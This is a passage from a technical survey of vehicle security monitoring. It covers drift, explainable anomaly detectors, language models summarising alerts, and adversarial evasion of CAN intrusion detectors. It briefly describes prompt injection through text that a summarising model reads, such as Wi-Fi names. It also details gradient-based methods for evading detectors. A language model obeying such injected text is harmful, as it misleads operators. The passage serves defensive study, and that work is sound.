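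A fault can also begin in the backend. Weiß, Stümpfle and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Cloud Environments of Connected Vehicles for Anomaly Detection*, ran a simulated cloud beside a working one and looked for differences. They built a service that helps electric cars find a charging station, using a public list of 54,223 German charging points. Three copies of the service ran on separate virtual machines and shared requests from programs that imitated vehicles. The simulation copied the cloud's layout and replayed its recorded workload.

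Under normal loads, simulated processor use was close to that of the real service, though slightly lower because the simulation left out background tasks. The researchers then shut down one of the service's three copies. If 300 requests arrive each minute, the simulation still assigns 100 to each copy, but in the real service the copies receive 150, 0 and 150. This difference immediately shows which copy failed.

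The researchers call the work a feasibility study. It used imitated vehicles and reported one injected failure. An analyst cannot tell from processor use whether the copy crashed or an attacker stopped it, and would need the server's login and command records to find out.

### Drift and retraining

A detector can also become less accurate because normal behaviour changes, for example after an update or with the seasons. Researchers call this concept drift. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists the main ways to adapt:

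- Combine several models and update the set as new data arrive.
- Retrain from scratch at intervals.
- Adjust the existing model with new data, without starting again.
- Let the model label new data itself when human labels are scarce.
- Use continual learning, which teaches new patterns while preserving old ones.

Self-labelling leaves the model open to the poisoning described earlier. Adjusting the model with only new data can make it forget older patterns, which is a problem when half the fleet has not yet installed an update and still produces those patterns.

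In July 2026, the same Stuttgart group tested adaptation with human feedback in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026). The test used four small ground vehicles connected over 5G to a valet-parking system with seven backend services. The software recorded each service's processor and memory use every second but did not examine signals from inside the vehicles.

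The system chooses one of seven existing detectors for each service. It learned these choices by reinforcement learning, gaining 40 points for finding an anomaly and losing 20 for missing one and 15 for a false alarm. The researchers injected spikes, gradual drifts and service failures to create more than 800,000 labelled data points, and kept 400,000 for the test. The system's F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.47 for a version that did not model the links between services and 0.11 for the best single detector applied to every service.

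Three statistical tests watch for drift, and the system raises a drift alarm only when all three agree. One adds up deviations from the old average, much like the cumulative-sum test described earlier. Another compares the distributions of old and new values, and the last counts unusual combinations of values. After a real software update, the anomaly detector's F1 score fell to 0.52, and the drift alarm followed about ten minutes after the update. The researchers then retrained the system on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data:

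| Stage | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.69 |
| After the update | 0.52 |
| After retraining, new data | 0.65 |
| After retraining, old data | 0.69 |

The mixture prevented forgetting in this test. But the "human" feedback consisted of the correct labels, so the study does not show how well the system would work with mistaken or overworked operators. The study also covers only one update. The drift alarm needs more testing because the published figures do not clearly match the rule for the third test, which requires the share of unusual values to at least double. The share rose only from 0.41 before the update to 0.60 after it.

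For a security team, the most worrying part of the design is how it handles unanswered alerts. During retraining, the system treats every alert as false unless an operator has confirmed it. This reduces repeated false alarms for staff, but if nobody reviews a real attack, retraining would make the detector ignore the next one. An attacker could exploit this to poison the model.

A manufacturer usually knows when its own updates will arrive, so it can recalibrate the detector before release instead of waiting for a drift alarm. It can keep the old detector for cars that have not updated. If drift appears without an update, the manufacturer should look for the cause before retraining.

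### An attacker who hides behind faults

Because faults are common, an attacker can use them as cover. Suppose a car sends 20 events a day and the network loses 2% of them. At least one event will be missing on 33% of days without an attack, so an attacker who controls the telematics unit can delete a single alert without attracting attention.

Resending makes deletion much easier to notice. In a fleet of 100,000 such cars, 2% loss would leave 40,000 events missing every day. If each car sends an event up to three times, hours apart, until the server acknowledges it, and the losses are independent, about 16 a day remain missing, few enough for analysts to examine. The server must sign its acknowledgements, or the attacker could forge one and make the car stop resending.

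A thief only needs to delay the alert. The ECU that creates the alerts can expose a withheld one by also sending a signed routine message every few seconds with the number of its latest alert. If a routine message lists alert 42 and that alert has not arrived, the VSOC can tell at once that it is missing. The attacker then has to block the routine messages as well, and complete silence from one car is conspicuous when nearby cars in the same cell are still connected. It is less conspicuous in the countryside, where an attacker can wait for a natural gap in coverage.

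The VSOC can also compare loss rates for different kinds of message. If a group of cars loses 2% of its routine messages but 10 of 25 alerts, chance is a poor explanation, because at a 2% loss rate only 0.5 lost alerts would be expected. Encrypting alerts and routine messages in the same format and size makes it harder for an attacker to delete only the alerts, provided the messages are encrypted before they reach the telematics unit.

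An attacker may instead want working equipment to appear faulty. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes adversaries who forge measurements to do this. If forged measurements make the satellite receiver look faulty and the VSOC tells the car to ignore it, the car loses one of its independent checks on wheel speed. A remote command to ignore a sensor should therefore expire after a fixed time unless a workshop confirms it.

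It will not always be clear whether a fault or an attack is responsible, so the car's automatic response should be acceptable in either case. If a car immobilises itself whenever it loses its connection, anyone with a jammer can stop it, and so can an ordinary outage. A better response is to keep driving, keep detecting intrusions on board, store the events and refuse remote commands until the car can verify the server again.

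## Explaining an anomalous reading to a cloud operator

Suppose an operator in the VSOC receives the message "anomaly score 0.9, threshold 0.5". The score means that some data departed from normal, but it does not identify what is wrong with the car. Before choosing a response, the operator has six questions:

| Question | What the score contributes | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which signal is wrong? | Nothing | An attribution, which divides the score among the signals |
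| Since when? | The time it crossed the threshold | Raw readings from before the alert |
| Compared with what? | Nothing | The normal data behind the comparison |
| On how many vehicles? | Nothing | A search of the fleet's events |
| Is it a fault or an attack? | Nothing | Message counters, logs and neighbouring cars |
| What should be done? | A rough idea of urgency | The cost of each possible response |

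The time of an alert can mislead an operator about when the attack began. In the slow masquerade attack described earlier, the false wheel speed rises by 2 km/h every second. If the detector tolerates a difference of 5 km/h from the satellite speed, the alert comes 2.5 seconds after the attack begins, and by then the ECUs have received 250 false frames. An alert record should therefore give the time of the first suspicious reading as well as the time of the alert.

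### Error for each signal

The simplest attribution needs almost no extra computation. An autoencoder reconstructs every signal, so the software can report each signal's error instead of only the average. The toy autoencoder described earlier replaces all four wheel speeds with their average. If the front-left wheel falsely shows 80 km/h, that average is 57.55 km/h, with these errors:

| Wheel | Reading (km/h) | Squared error | Share of the total |
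|---|---|---|---|
| Front left (false) | 80.0 | 504.0 | 75% |
| Front right | 50.2 | 54.0 | 8% |
| Rear left | 49.9 | 58.5 | 9% |
| Rear right | 50.1 | 55.5 | 8% |

The false reading has the largest error, so the operator would first check the wheel it came from. But the three genuine readings now look wrong too, because the false reading has shifted the average used to represent them all. Their squared errors were at most 0.0225 before the attack and are now above 50.

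Some signals are harder to reconstruct than others, so developers may divide each signal's error by a threshold for that signal. This can rank a false reading below genuine ones even when its error is the largest. Suppose the front-left sensor, which gives the false reading, is noisy and has a threshold of 1.0, while the others have thresholds of 0.1. The false reading then has a ratio of 504, and the genuine ones have ratios of 540, 585 and 555.

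### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the winnings are the anomaly score and the players are the signals. Let v(S) be the score when the signals in a set S keep their actual readings and all the others take normal "baseline" values. For n signals, the share of signal i is

share of i = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

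where |S| is the number of signals in S. The formula measures how much the score rises when signal i joins each possible set, then takes a weighted average.

Suppose a detector monitors wheel speed and satellite speed, and its score is 0 when both are normal. An abnormal wheel speed alone gives 0.6, an abnormal satellite speed alone gives 0.1, and both together give 0.9. With two signals, each weight is one half:

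- Wheel speed: ½ × (0.6 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7
- Satellite speed: ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.2

The shares add up to the score of 0.9. Of that score, 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2 appears only when both readings are abnormal, and the formula splits this part equally between the two signals.

Calculating exact Shapley values for two signals requires four runs of the model, but 107 signals would require about 1.6 × 10³². Software such as SHAP, a widely used tool for Shapley values, therefore has to approximate them for most models. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026), a study of detectors for internet-connected devices, lists the repeated runs as an obstacle. If the software tries 1,000 sets of signals against 100 baseline samples and each run takes half a millisecond, one explanation takes 50 seconds, which is acceptable for an analyst but too slow for a braking system.

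The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. Suppose a detector's score is simply the difference between a wheel speed of 80 km/h and a satellite speed of 50 km/h, which is 30. With the same normal value for both signals, the shares are:

| Baseline (km/h) | Score with wheel reading only | Score with satellite reading only | Wheel's share | Satellite's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
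| 65 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

An operator using a baseline from town driving would suspect the wheel speed, while one using a baseline from faster roads would suspect the satellite receiver. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the detector can establish only that the two speeds disagree, and no attribution can show which one is false.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) used 100 samples from the training data as the baseline for explaining a neural network. *XAI-SOH-FL* suggests that importance values from a model shared by many clients may not fit one client's data. In a vehicle fleet, for example, a delivery van that stops every few minutes could look abnormal beside the fleet average. A baseline from the same vehicle model, software version and speed range is usually better, and the alert record should state which baseline the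 software used.

A large share also does not establish a cause. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that SHAP describes associations inside a trained model, which alone do not show that an explanation is correct or that analysts trust it. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that SHAP values cannot prove malicious intent. In the two-signal case, the wheel speed's 0.7 means that its reading raised the score most, not that there is a 70% probability that someone tampered with the wheel speed.

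### Nearest normal example and smallest change

An operator may find a comparison easier to understand than a list of shares. The software can search attack-free recordings for the example closest to the flagged reading and show the two side by side. Suppose the wheel speed is 80 km/h, but the satellite speed and a speed calculated from the engine and gear are both 50 km/h. Suppose also that the recordings contain one example with all three at 50 km/h and another with all three at 60 km/h.

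If the software adds up the absolute differences, the example at 50 is closer (30 against 40), and the operator sees that only the wheel speed differs. If it squares the differences first, the example at 60 is closer (600 against 900), and all three readings look wrong.

Another method calculates the smallest change that would remove the alert, known as a counterfactual. Wickramasinghe, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *RX-ADS*, used this for CAN traffic. Their software solves

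minimise (flagged values − changed values)², summed over all features

subject to two conditions: the changed values must score no higher than the threshold, and each must stay within the range of the training data.

Suppose the detector in the three-speed example raises an alert when any two speeds differ by more than 1 km/h. Clearing the alert with the smallest sum of squared changes lowers the wheel speed to 60.7 km/h and raises the other two to 59.7 km/h. Changing as few signals as possible lowers only the wheel speed, to 51 km/h. The second explanation is more useful to an operator who expects one false signal, but it would mislead the operator if the attacker had falsified the other two.

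The result describes the detector's decision boundary, not the car's real speed. The detector would not have raised the alert at a wheel speed of 51 km/h, but the car's true speed was 50 km/h.

### Vehicle detectors with explanations

RX-ADS is an autoencoder that learns from normal traffic, which it summarises by features such as the number of frames and identifiers in a short window. On the Car-Hacking dataset, its F1 score was 99.67% for flooding and 99.51% for fuzzing. The counterfactuals for flooding mainly removed frames with the identifier 0000, and those for fuzzing reduced the number of different identifiers. The researchers confirmed that these patterns matched published knowledge of the attacks. The patterns also resemble the trivial rule described earlier, which suggests that this test did not need a neural network.

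Fuzzing did not have the same effect across datasets. In OTIDS, it reduced the number of different identifiers in a window, probably because the false frames delayed genuine ones. An operator therefore cannot learn one typical explanation for each kind of attack. RX-ADS left out payload values in these tests, so it could not have identified a false wheel speed.

*A Real-time Explainable Anomaly Detection System for Connected Vehicles* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Chacko, 2022) describes an autoencoder that checks speed, steering and distance to the side of the road, using signals from a driving simulator. For each signal, it reports how far the error exceeds that signal's threshold. It responded within 8 milliseconds and had an average AUC of 0.95 over 16 attacks on the steering. In one gradual attack, it missed the first 38 readings.

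The explanation of that attack showed large errors for both steering and distance to the side, and the paper suggests that an inspector look at the distance first. But the attacker had altered the steering, and the distance was abnormal because the simulated car really was leaving the road. An inspector who followed the paper's suggestion would examine a consequence of the attack before its cause.

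In *X-CANIDS*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on 107 signals decoded from a Hyundai Sonata. They took a snapshot of the signals every 5 milliseconds and gave an autoencoder 150 snapshots at a time. The software divides each signal's error by a threshold, which is the signal's mean error in training plus three standard deviations. If the largest ratio exceeds 28.2, the software raises an alert and names the signal with that ratio. For example, if a signal's threshold is 0.001, an error of 0.05 gives a ratio of 50 and triggers an alert.

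The detector had an AUC of 0.9929 on simulated attacks. The researchers then examined its explanations during six of them:

| Attack | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Errors on almost all signals, with the odometer always first |
| False engine speed in a diagnostic message | The correct signal first, with errors on three genuine engine-speed signals |
| False frames with identifier 162 | A signal from that message first |
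| Masquerade with a false vehicle speed | The correct signal first, with errors on all four genuine wheel speeds |
| Suspension of a diagnostic message | An error on vehicle speed, but only when the car's speed differed from 68 km/h |
| False coolant temperature | The correct signal first |

In the masquerade attack, as in the toy autoencoder, a false speed made related, genuine speeds look wrong too. In the suspension attack, the software kept the last value it had received, so the speed looked wrong only when the car's real speed differed from that value. An operator might search for a false speed when the real problem was missing frames, which a timer would have identified.

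An explanation also can't help the operator if the system raises no alert. X-CANIDS detected only 4% of the false data sent under one power-steering identifier. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that its delay of 38 to 73 milliseconds on an automotive computer was too long for an automatic response to frames that arrive every 10 milliseconds.

Some explanations do not name a signal. *CANGuard* (2026) used SHAP to rank the eight payload bytes of CAN frames and found that the fifth and sixth contributed most. An operator needs the frame's identifier and the manufacturer's signal definitions to tell whether those bytes hold a speed, a temperature or a counter.

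For cars with automotive Ethernet, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *X-SPUR*, trained a language model on packets instead of text. It predicts each piece of a packet from the earlier ones and measures the surprisal of the actual value:

surprisal = −log(predicted probability)

With natural logarithms, a value the model considers 50% likely has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a six-in-a-million probability has a surprisal of about 12. In one attack, a network port that never appeared in normal traffic had a surprisal of nearly 12, so an analyst could see at once which field was odd. Kim and Jeong stress that surprisal measures departure from normal traffic, not malice.

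The detector had an AUC of 0.9987, compared with 0.9969 for the best earlier design, AERO. This lead is doubtful, since five repeat runs with different random starting values averaged 0.9939 and none reached 0.9987. The detector's explanation is a more convincing advantage, because AERO measures the distance from a learned normal point in a compressed space, and that distance does not translate back into packet fields.

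X-SPUR missed 15.8% of the windows with injected video frames. The attack mainly changed a timestamp that is unpredictable even in normal traffic. The group of fields that includes this timestamp also caused many of the false positives, and two video streams produced 61% of them. A developer can use this to treat those streams separately instead of lowering the threshold, which would add about two false positives for every missed window it recovered.

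Explanations can also show which inputs have no effect on a model's decisions. Kalalas, Mulinka and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Vehicle Condition Monitoring with Cell-Aware Edge Service Migration*, sent telemetry from a SEAT Ateca over 5G to a fault detector on nearby servers. Their analysis showed that brake pressure and accelerator position did not affect the detector's decisions. The detector therefore cannot detect a false brake pressure reading if its other inputs are normal, however extreme the reading is. This may partly explain why it missed many isolated faults, although it detected all the artificial faults that lasted for 10 or 100 consecutive readings.

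### Language models that read traffic or draft responses

A large language model can turn an attribution into sentences or read the traffic itself. In *CAN-QA*, Chen, Deevi and colleagues (2026) tested the second use with 33,128 questions about short stretches of traffic from the Car-Hacking dataset. Half were true-or-false and half were multiple-choice with four options. Seven open models answered 47% to 59% of the true-or-false questions correctly, where random guessing would average 50%, and 25% to 40% of the multiple-choice questions, where it would average 25%.

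The models did best at questions about counts and labelled attacks. For instance, three of them were 83% to 95% accurate at identifying whether one hidden frame was part of an attack. This is weak evidence that they can detect attacks, because the text they received included the labels of the other frames.

In the multiple-choice section, accuracy fell to about 12% on questions about whether payload changes were plausible compared with normal traffic, and to between 5% and 25% on questions about errors in the recording. The published prompts contain the traffic and the question but no statistics on normal traffic, which may explain many of the wrong answers. Giving one model five worked examples raised its true-or-false accuracy from about 59% to 69%.

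The benchmark covers only small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which Chen and colleagues chose because they might run inside a vehicle. Its results are weak evidence about the much larger models available to a VSOC. Whatever the model's size, though, ordinary software should do the counting. One model in the test wrongly accepted a statement that a window contained more than 30 identifiers, which a short program could have checked without error.

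In *Natural Language-Based Explainable Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*, Machado, Scherer and colleagues (2026) gave three older commercial models the same SHAP plots and asked what the attacker was doing. For false CAN frames, ChatGPT 4o described a stealthy attack that imitated normal traffic, and DeepSeek V3 partly agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the changes abrupt and easy to detect. The researchers regard these as complementary perspectives, but an operator would have to choose between them. The plot could not show which description was right, because it ranks signals by influence and has no time axis.

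The texts also contain plausible errors. DeepSeek's published answers give the steering angle's identifier as 280, but the plot shows 2B0. Gemini seems to have read "Stat", probably short for "status", as "statistics". In the fuzzing example, DeepSeek emphasised lateral acceleration, which was not among the most prominent signals in the plot. The researchers attribute such choices to the models' knowledge of vehicles. Operators need labels that distinguish sentences based on general knowledge from those that report the detector's evidence.

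*RAVEN* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for handling attacks on websites, not vehicles, in which an analyst must approve the diagnosis before any response. A language model retrieves documentation about the suspected attack, discards irrelevant passages and writes a verdict. Once the analyst approves the verdict, the model checks whether the target is vulnerable and drafts a firewall rule, which staff apply by hand. A VSOC could require the same approval, so that it never sends a car a command based on an unreviewed diagnosis. The team's user study is still under way.

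### Alert fatigue and the missing evidence from analysts

Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many worthless alerts that they stop examining them carefully. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) studied two customers of a commercial security centre outside the car industry. Over 390 days, the centre's detection rules produced about 30 million alerts (about 77,000 a day), while staff reported 42 incidents (about one every nine days). The alert total includes alerts from rules the centre had switched off for being too noisy, so analysts did not see all of them.

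A minority of the rules caused most of the alerts. Rules created more unnecessary work when they did not limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed attempts. A VSOC should therefore fix its noisiest detectors before it explains their alerts. If 100 cars send the same false alarm after an update, operators waste less time on one grouped alert than on 100 separate explanations, however clear.

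Researchers working on explainable vehicle detectors say that explanations help analysts, but their studies did not test whether analysts make better decisions with them. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared explanations with published knowledge, Jeong and colleagues checked which signals had the largest errors, and Machado and colleagues compared texts from different models. These tests show whether an explanation is plausible or identifies the attacked signal. Machado and colleagues cite user studies in which GPT-4's narratives improved understanding, but those studies were not about vehicle security.

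A manufacturer can measure the benefit of explanations by giving analysts simulated cases with and without them, including some with wrong explanations. Suppose analysts choose correctly in 70% of cases without an explanation, 85% with a correct one and 40% with a wrong one. If a fifth of the explanations are wrong, analysts choose correctly in 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76% of cases, a modest gain over having no explanations. If two fifths are wrong, the figure falls to 67%, which is worse than having none.

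### How an attacker can mislead the operator

An attacker who cannot prevent an alert may still be able to direct attention to the wrong signal. In the toy autoencoder, suppose the attacker sets three of the four wheel speeds to 80 km/h and leaves the last at its true value of 50.1 km/h. The average rises to 72.5 km/h, and the genuine reading accounts for 75% of the total error. An operator who trusts the attribution would order a replacement for the one wheel sensor whose reading is correct.

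An even simpler attack uses a decoy. If an attacker falsifies the wheel speed and the outside temperature together, and the temperature has the larger error ratio, a record that names only the top signal will omit the wheel speed, which is the dangerous one. In the fuzzing test of X-CANIDS, the odometer stayed at the top while almost every other signal was also abnormal, which shows how this could happen. The record should list every signal above its threshold, starting with those that affect steering or braking.

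Attackers can also target the explanation software. An attacker who can replace the baseline samples could shift the attribution from wheel speed to satellite speed, as in the earlier table, without changing the score. The manufacturer should sign and version the baseline samples, as it does with detector settings.

If a language model summarises the alert, the attacker may also be able to put instructions into text that the model reads, such as the name of a phone or Wi-Fi network. The VSOC should exclude such text where possible and prevent the model from sending commands.

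The VSOC can test an attribution by replacing one signal at a time with a normal value and recomputing the score. In the original two-signal case, replacing the wheel speed lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, which removes the alert. Replacing the satellite speed lowers it only to 0.6, which is still above the threshold of 0.5. The VSOC should repeat the test with another reasonable normal value. If the result changes, it should record a disagreement between the signals rather than name one as the cause.

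### A model alert record

This invented record answers as many of the operator's questions as the evidence allows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Wheel speed disagrees with two other speed sources |
| Time | First suspicious reading 14:03:07.2; alert 14:03:07.9; continuing |
| Readings | Wheel 80 km/h; satellite 50 km/h; engine and gear 50 km/h |
| Score | 0.9, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Attribution | Wheel speed 0.7; satellite speed 0.2 |
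| Baseline | 500 attack-free windows; same model and software; 40 to 60 km/h |
| Change that removes the alert | Wheel speed from 80 to 51 km/h |
| Frame timing | 100 wheel-speed frames a second, as normal |
| Other vehicles | 12 of 2,000 similar cars today; about 2 expected |
| Communication | Valid signatures; no missing messages |
| Recent changes | No software update or workshop visit in the past week |
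| Causes not yet excluded | Failed wheel sensor; fault in the braking ECU; masquerade attack |
| Stored evidence | Raw frames from 30 seconds before the alert to 30 seconds after it |

The normal frame rate makes added frames unlikely. An isolated sensor failure is less likely because 12 cars are affected, though they could all contain parts from the same faulty batch. The list of remaining causes helps keep an operator from mistaking the attribution for a diagnosis. If a language model summarizes the record, ordinary software should check each number and identifier in the summary against the record's fields.

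### Choosing a response

The operator has four main options, each with a different cost if the choice is wrong:

| Option | Cost if there is no attack | Cost if there is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Almost none | The attack continues, and the car may overwrite evidence |
| Ask for logs | Data, staff time and some loss of privacy | The attack continues while analysts examine the logs |
| Restrict a function | The driver loses, for example, adaptive cruise control | Some harm remains if the operator restricts the wrong function |
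| Update the fleet | A bad update may cause faults in thousands of cars | A hasty fix may miss the flaw and alert the attacker |

For a single car, a manufacturer can compare the first three options by their expected cost. Suppose watching costs nothing if the alert is false and 10,000 units if it is an attack. Asking for logs costs 20 or 2,000, and restricting a function costs 500 or 600. If the probability of an attack is 1%, the expected costs are:

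- Watch: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100
- Ask for logs: 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 39.8
- Restrict a function: 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 600 = 501

Asking for logs is the cheapest choice here. Watching is cheapest when the probability is below about 0.25%, and restriction is cheapest when it is above about 26%. These thresholds depend on invented figures, but a manufacturer can set its own thresholds before an incident, when there is time to decide.

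The restriction also has to match the cause. If the operator wrongly suspects the satellite receiver and tells the car to ignore it, the car loses one of the sources that contradicted the false wheel speed. Disabling adaptive cruise control is safer, provided the car first warns the driver and hands over control gradually, because the operator does not need to know which speed is false. For a driverless car, the equivalent may be a lower speed limit or a controlled stop in a safe place.

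In the model record, the operator might estimate a 10% chance of an attack and request logs from all 12 cars. If the logs show that the false frames came from the telematics unit, the probability rises well above 26%, and the operator can restrict cruise control in those cars and block wheel-speed frames from that unit at the gateway. The other 1,988 cars may have the same flaw, but engineers should reproduce the attack and test the fix before releasing an update. They can then install it on 20 cars, compare those cars' alerts and faults with those of the other cars for a day, and update the rest in stages.

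## Assessing attacks on the detector itself

An attacker who knows that a car has a learned detector can design an attack to avoid it. The test procedure described earlier does not measure this, because it uses attacks that nobody adapted to the detector. A detector may therefore find 99% of the attacks in a public dataset and still miss most of those that a well-informed attacker would send. An adversarial assessment searches for such attacks on recordings or a test bench, in five steps:

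1. **Fix the attacker's knowledge.** State whether the attacker is white-box, grey-box or black-box, and which recordings they could obtain.
2. **Limit the changes to valid frames.** Allow only changes that the attacker could really send on the bus.
3. **Search for changes that lower the anomaly score.** Start from attacks that the detector catches, and use several search methods.
4. **Check that each attack still has its effect.** An altered attack that no longer changes the car's behaviour is harmless.
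5. **Repeat the search against the defended detector.** Assume that the attacker knows about the defence.

### The attacker's goal as a formula

If x is the original attack and x′ the altered one, the attacker's task is to

minimise the difference between x′ and x

subject to three conditions:

- score of x′ ≤ threshold
- x′ contains only valid frames
- effect of x′ ≥ required effect

Longari and colleagues define the goal by the first two conditions and examine the effect separately. Keeping the difference small helps preserve the effect but does not guarantee it.

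The second condition restricts the search in several ways. A frame must keep its identifier and length, or other ECUs may ignore it. Each payload byte must be a whole number from 0 to 255, so the Camry's wheel speed can be 51.00 or 51.01 km/h but not 51.004. Any counter or checksum in the payload must also be correct. The search may change only the frames that the attacker controls. If it also adjusts the genuine engine speed to match a false wheel speed, the result does not show what an attacker who can send only 0B0 frames could do.

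The third condition can change the result. Suppose the detector forecasts a wheel speed of 50 km/h and raises an alert when a reading differs by more than 1 km/h. The smallest change that hides a false speed of 80 km/h lowers it to 51 km/h, which avoids the alert but also removes almost all of the error. If the attacker needs an error of at least 10 km/h, no single frame meets all three conditions. A slow rise over many frames might meet them, so the assessor has to test sequences as well.

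### Searching with gradients and substitutes

Most searches use the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose a detector's score is (speed − 50)² / 100, with a threshold of 1. At 80 km/h the score is 9 and the gradient is 0.6 per km/h. The gradient is positive, so a lower speed gives a lower score. With steps of 5 km/h, the search proceeds as follows:

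| Speed (km/h) | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 6.25 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |

The attack stops at a reading of 60 km/h, which is still wrong by 10 km/h but no longer triggers an alert. With dozens of signals, the gradient also shows which one affects the score most.

The common methods differ mainly in how they take steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) resembles BIM but starts from a random point near the original. DeepFool bases its step size on the estimated distance to the threshold. In the example, it would divide the excess score of 8 by the gradient of 0.6, giving a first step of 13.3 km/h.

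Grey-box and black-box attackers cannot calculate the real detector's gradient, so they search against a substitute model. If the result also evades the real detector, the attack has transferred. Transfer depends on how closely the substitute's predictions match the real detector's. For example, if the real detector predicts 50 km/h, a search against a substitute that predicts 48 km/h stops at 58 km/h, which the real detector scores at 0.64 and accepts. If the substitute predicts 52 km/h, the search stops at 62 km/h, which scores 1.44 and raises an alert.

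An assessor needs substitutes too, because a decision tree has no useful gradient.

### Six detectors under attack

In June 2025, Longari and colleagues tested attacks at all three levels of knowledge against six payload detectors. Two are autoencoders. One is small and examines a single frame at a time, and the other, CANdito, reconstructs windows of 40 frames. The remaining four detectors predict a frame from the previous 39, two with LSTMs and two with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler kind of network with memory.

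The main dataset was ReCAN, a public collection of CAN recordings. The researchers used more than two hours of city and highway driving in an Alfa Romeo Giulia. These recordings contain no attacks, so they added simulated ones to 12 identifiers. In the masquerade attacks, for instance, they replaced 25 consecutive frames with older ones or gradually moved one signal to a false value. They also used false gear and engine-speed readings from Car-Hacking, the dataset with crude attacks described earlier.

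For the black-box test, the researchers trained the substitute and the target on separate parts of each dataset. Both parts of ReCAN came from the same car, so an attacker with recordings from another car of the same model might do worse.

These were the largest falls in recall on ReCAN:

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Larger LSTM predictor | Random payloads | 84% | 24% |
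| Grey-box | Larger GRU predictor | Added frames with replayed values | 69% | 30% |
| Black-box | Small autoencoder | One signal moved gradually to its minimum | 52% | 8% |

The falls are about 60, 39 and 43 percentage points. Surprisingly, the black-box fall is larger than the grey-box one, although the black-box attacker knows less. The black-box substitute, however, had the same design as the target, so the attacker had in effect guessed the design correctly. The researchers found no clear advantage from a matching design overall, but for this attack the published figures show one for most of the detectors. Black-box falls of around 20 points were more typical for the predictors.

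Averaged across both datasets, DeepFool lowered recall by 31 points in white-box tests and by about 10 points in both grey-box and black-box tests. Access to the training data therefore helped the attacker much less than access to the model itself. Manufacturers have good reason to protect the copy of the detector stored in the cloud, but they should not rely on secrecy alone.

CANdito, an autoencoder, resisted the attacks best, with an average recall of 71% in the white-box tests, compared with 45% to 49% for the predictors. Not all autoencoders were as robust. The small one averaged only 35%, partly because it could not detect replayed frames even before the researchers altered them. CANdito also did poorly on masquerade attacks with replayed frames, where its recall fell from 36% to 12%.

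On Car-Hacking, every detector found all the unaltered attacks, but DeepFool reduced the small autoencoder's recall for false engine speeds from 100% to 15%. No other method achieved any evasion on this dataset, so an assessor who had used only BIM would have reported perfect robustness. The signals in these attacks are almost constant, so the result may not apply to more varied traffic. The paper is also inconsistent about CANdito. According to the text, no substitute evaded it in the grey-box tests on this dataset, but the table for false gear values shows a fall from 100% to 14%.

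Some changes made attacks easier to detect. A replayed frame is an exact copy of valid traffic, and altering it can produce a combination of values that the car never sends. The small autoencoder detected almost none of the unaltered replays but up to 7% of the altered ones. In another attack, recall for the predictors rose by 12 to 17 points, but this increase may come from a mismatch between the two sets of test data, because the average change to the signals rounds to zero in some of those tests.

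Other changes avoided detection but removed the attack's effect. When an attack changed only one signal, the search often moved the false signal back towards the value the genuine ECU would have sent, so the result was almost the same as no attack. The researchers examined this in example plots but did not count how many evasions remained harmful, and had no test vehicle in which to measure the effect.

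Time also limits the attacker, because searching for an attack requires running the model many times, which is too slow for frames that arrive every few milliseconds. The researchers therefore tested whether attacks calculated in advance would work against the four predictors later in the recording. These attacks worked reliably for only two of the 12 identifiers, both with slowly changing signals. For the other ten, an attack worked only if the traffic before it was almost identical to the traffic used in the calculation.

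### What a 100% success rate can hide

In February 2026, Hossain and Moriano tested four tree-based detectors and a neural network on ROAD, the dataset with real injected frames. They kept each frame's identifier and length fixed and changed each payload byte by at most 1 or 5. They calculated the changes using a neural network, then tested the tree-based detectors on the same altered frames.

The researchers also altered normal frames to see whether an attacker could cause false alarms. The highest false-alarm rate was 1.8% of the altered frames. At that rate, an attacker who altered 100 frames a second would cause about 6,500 false alerts an hour. An attacker who only wants to waste analysts' time could more easily send frames that are obviously wrong.

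Missed attacks were a much bigger problem. The neural network was useless against the attack that sets the engine coolant temperature to its maximum, missing all 88 frames even when they were unaltered. It also missed all six altered frames, but this 100% miss rate, the most striking figure, does not show that the alterations worked.

The published success rate has this problem throughout, because it counts every altered attack frame that the detector misses, including any that it would have missed anyway. The attack that switches the reversing lights on gives better evidence because it has about 15,200 frames and most of the detectors missed few of them at first:

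| Detector | Missed before changes | Missed after FGSM | Missed after PGD, up to 5 per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 1.8% | 95% |
| Random forest | 1.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| Extra trees | 1.8% | 1.8% | 50% |
| XGBoost | 2.1% | 2.1% | 93% |
| Neural network | 11% | 11% | 46% |

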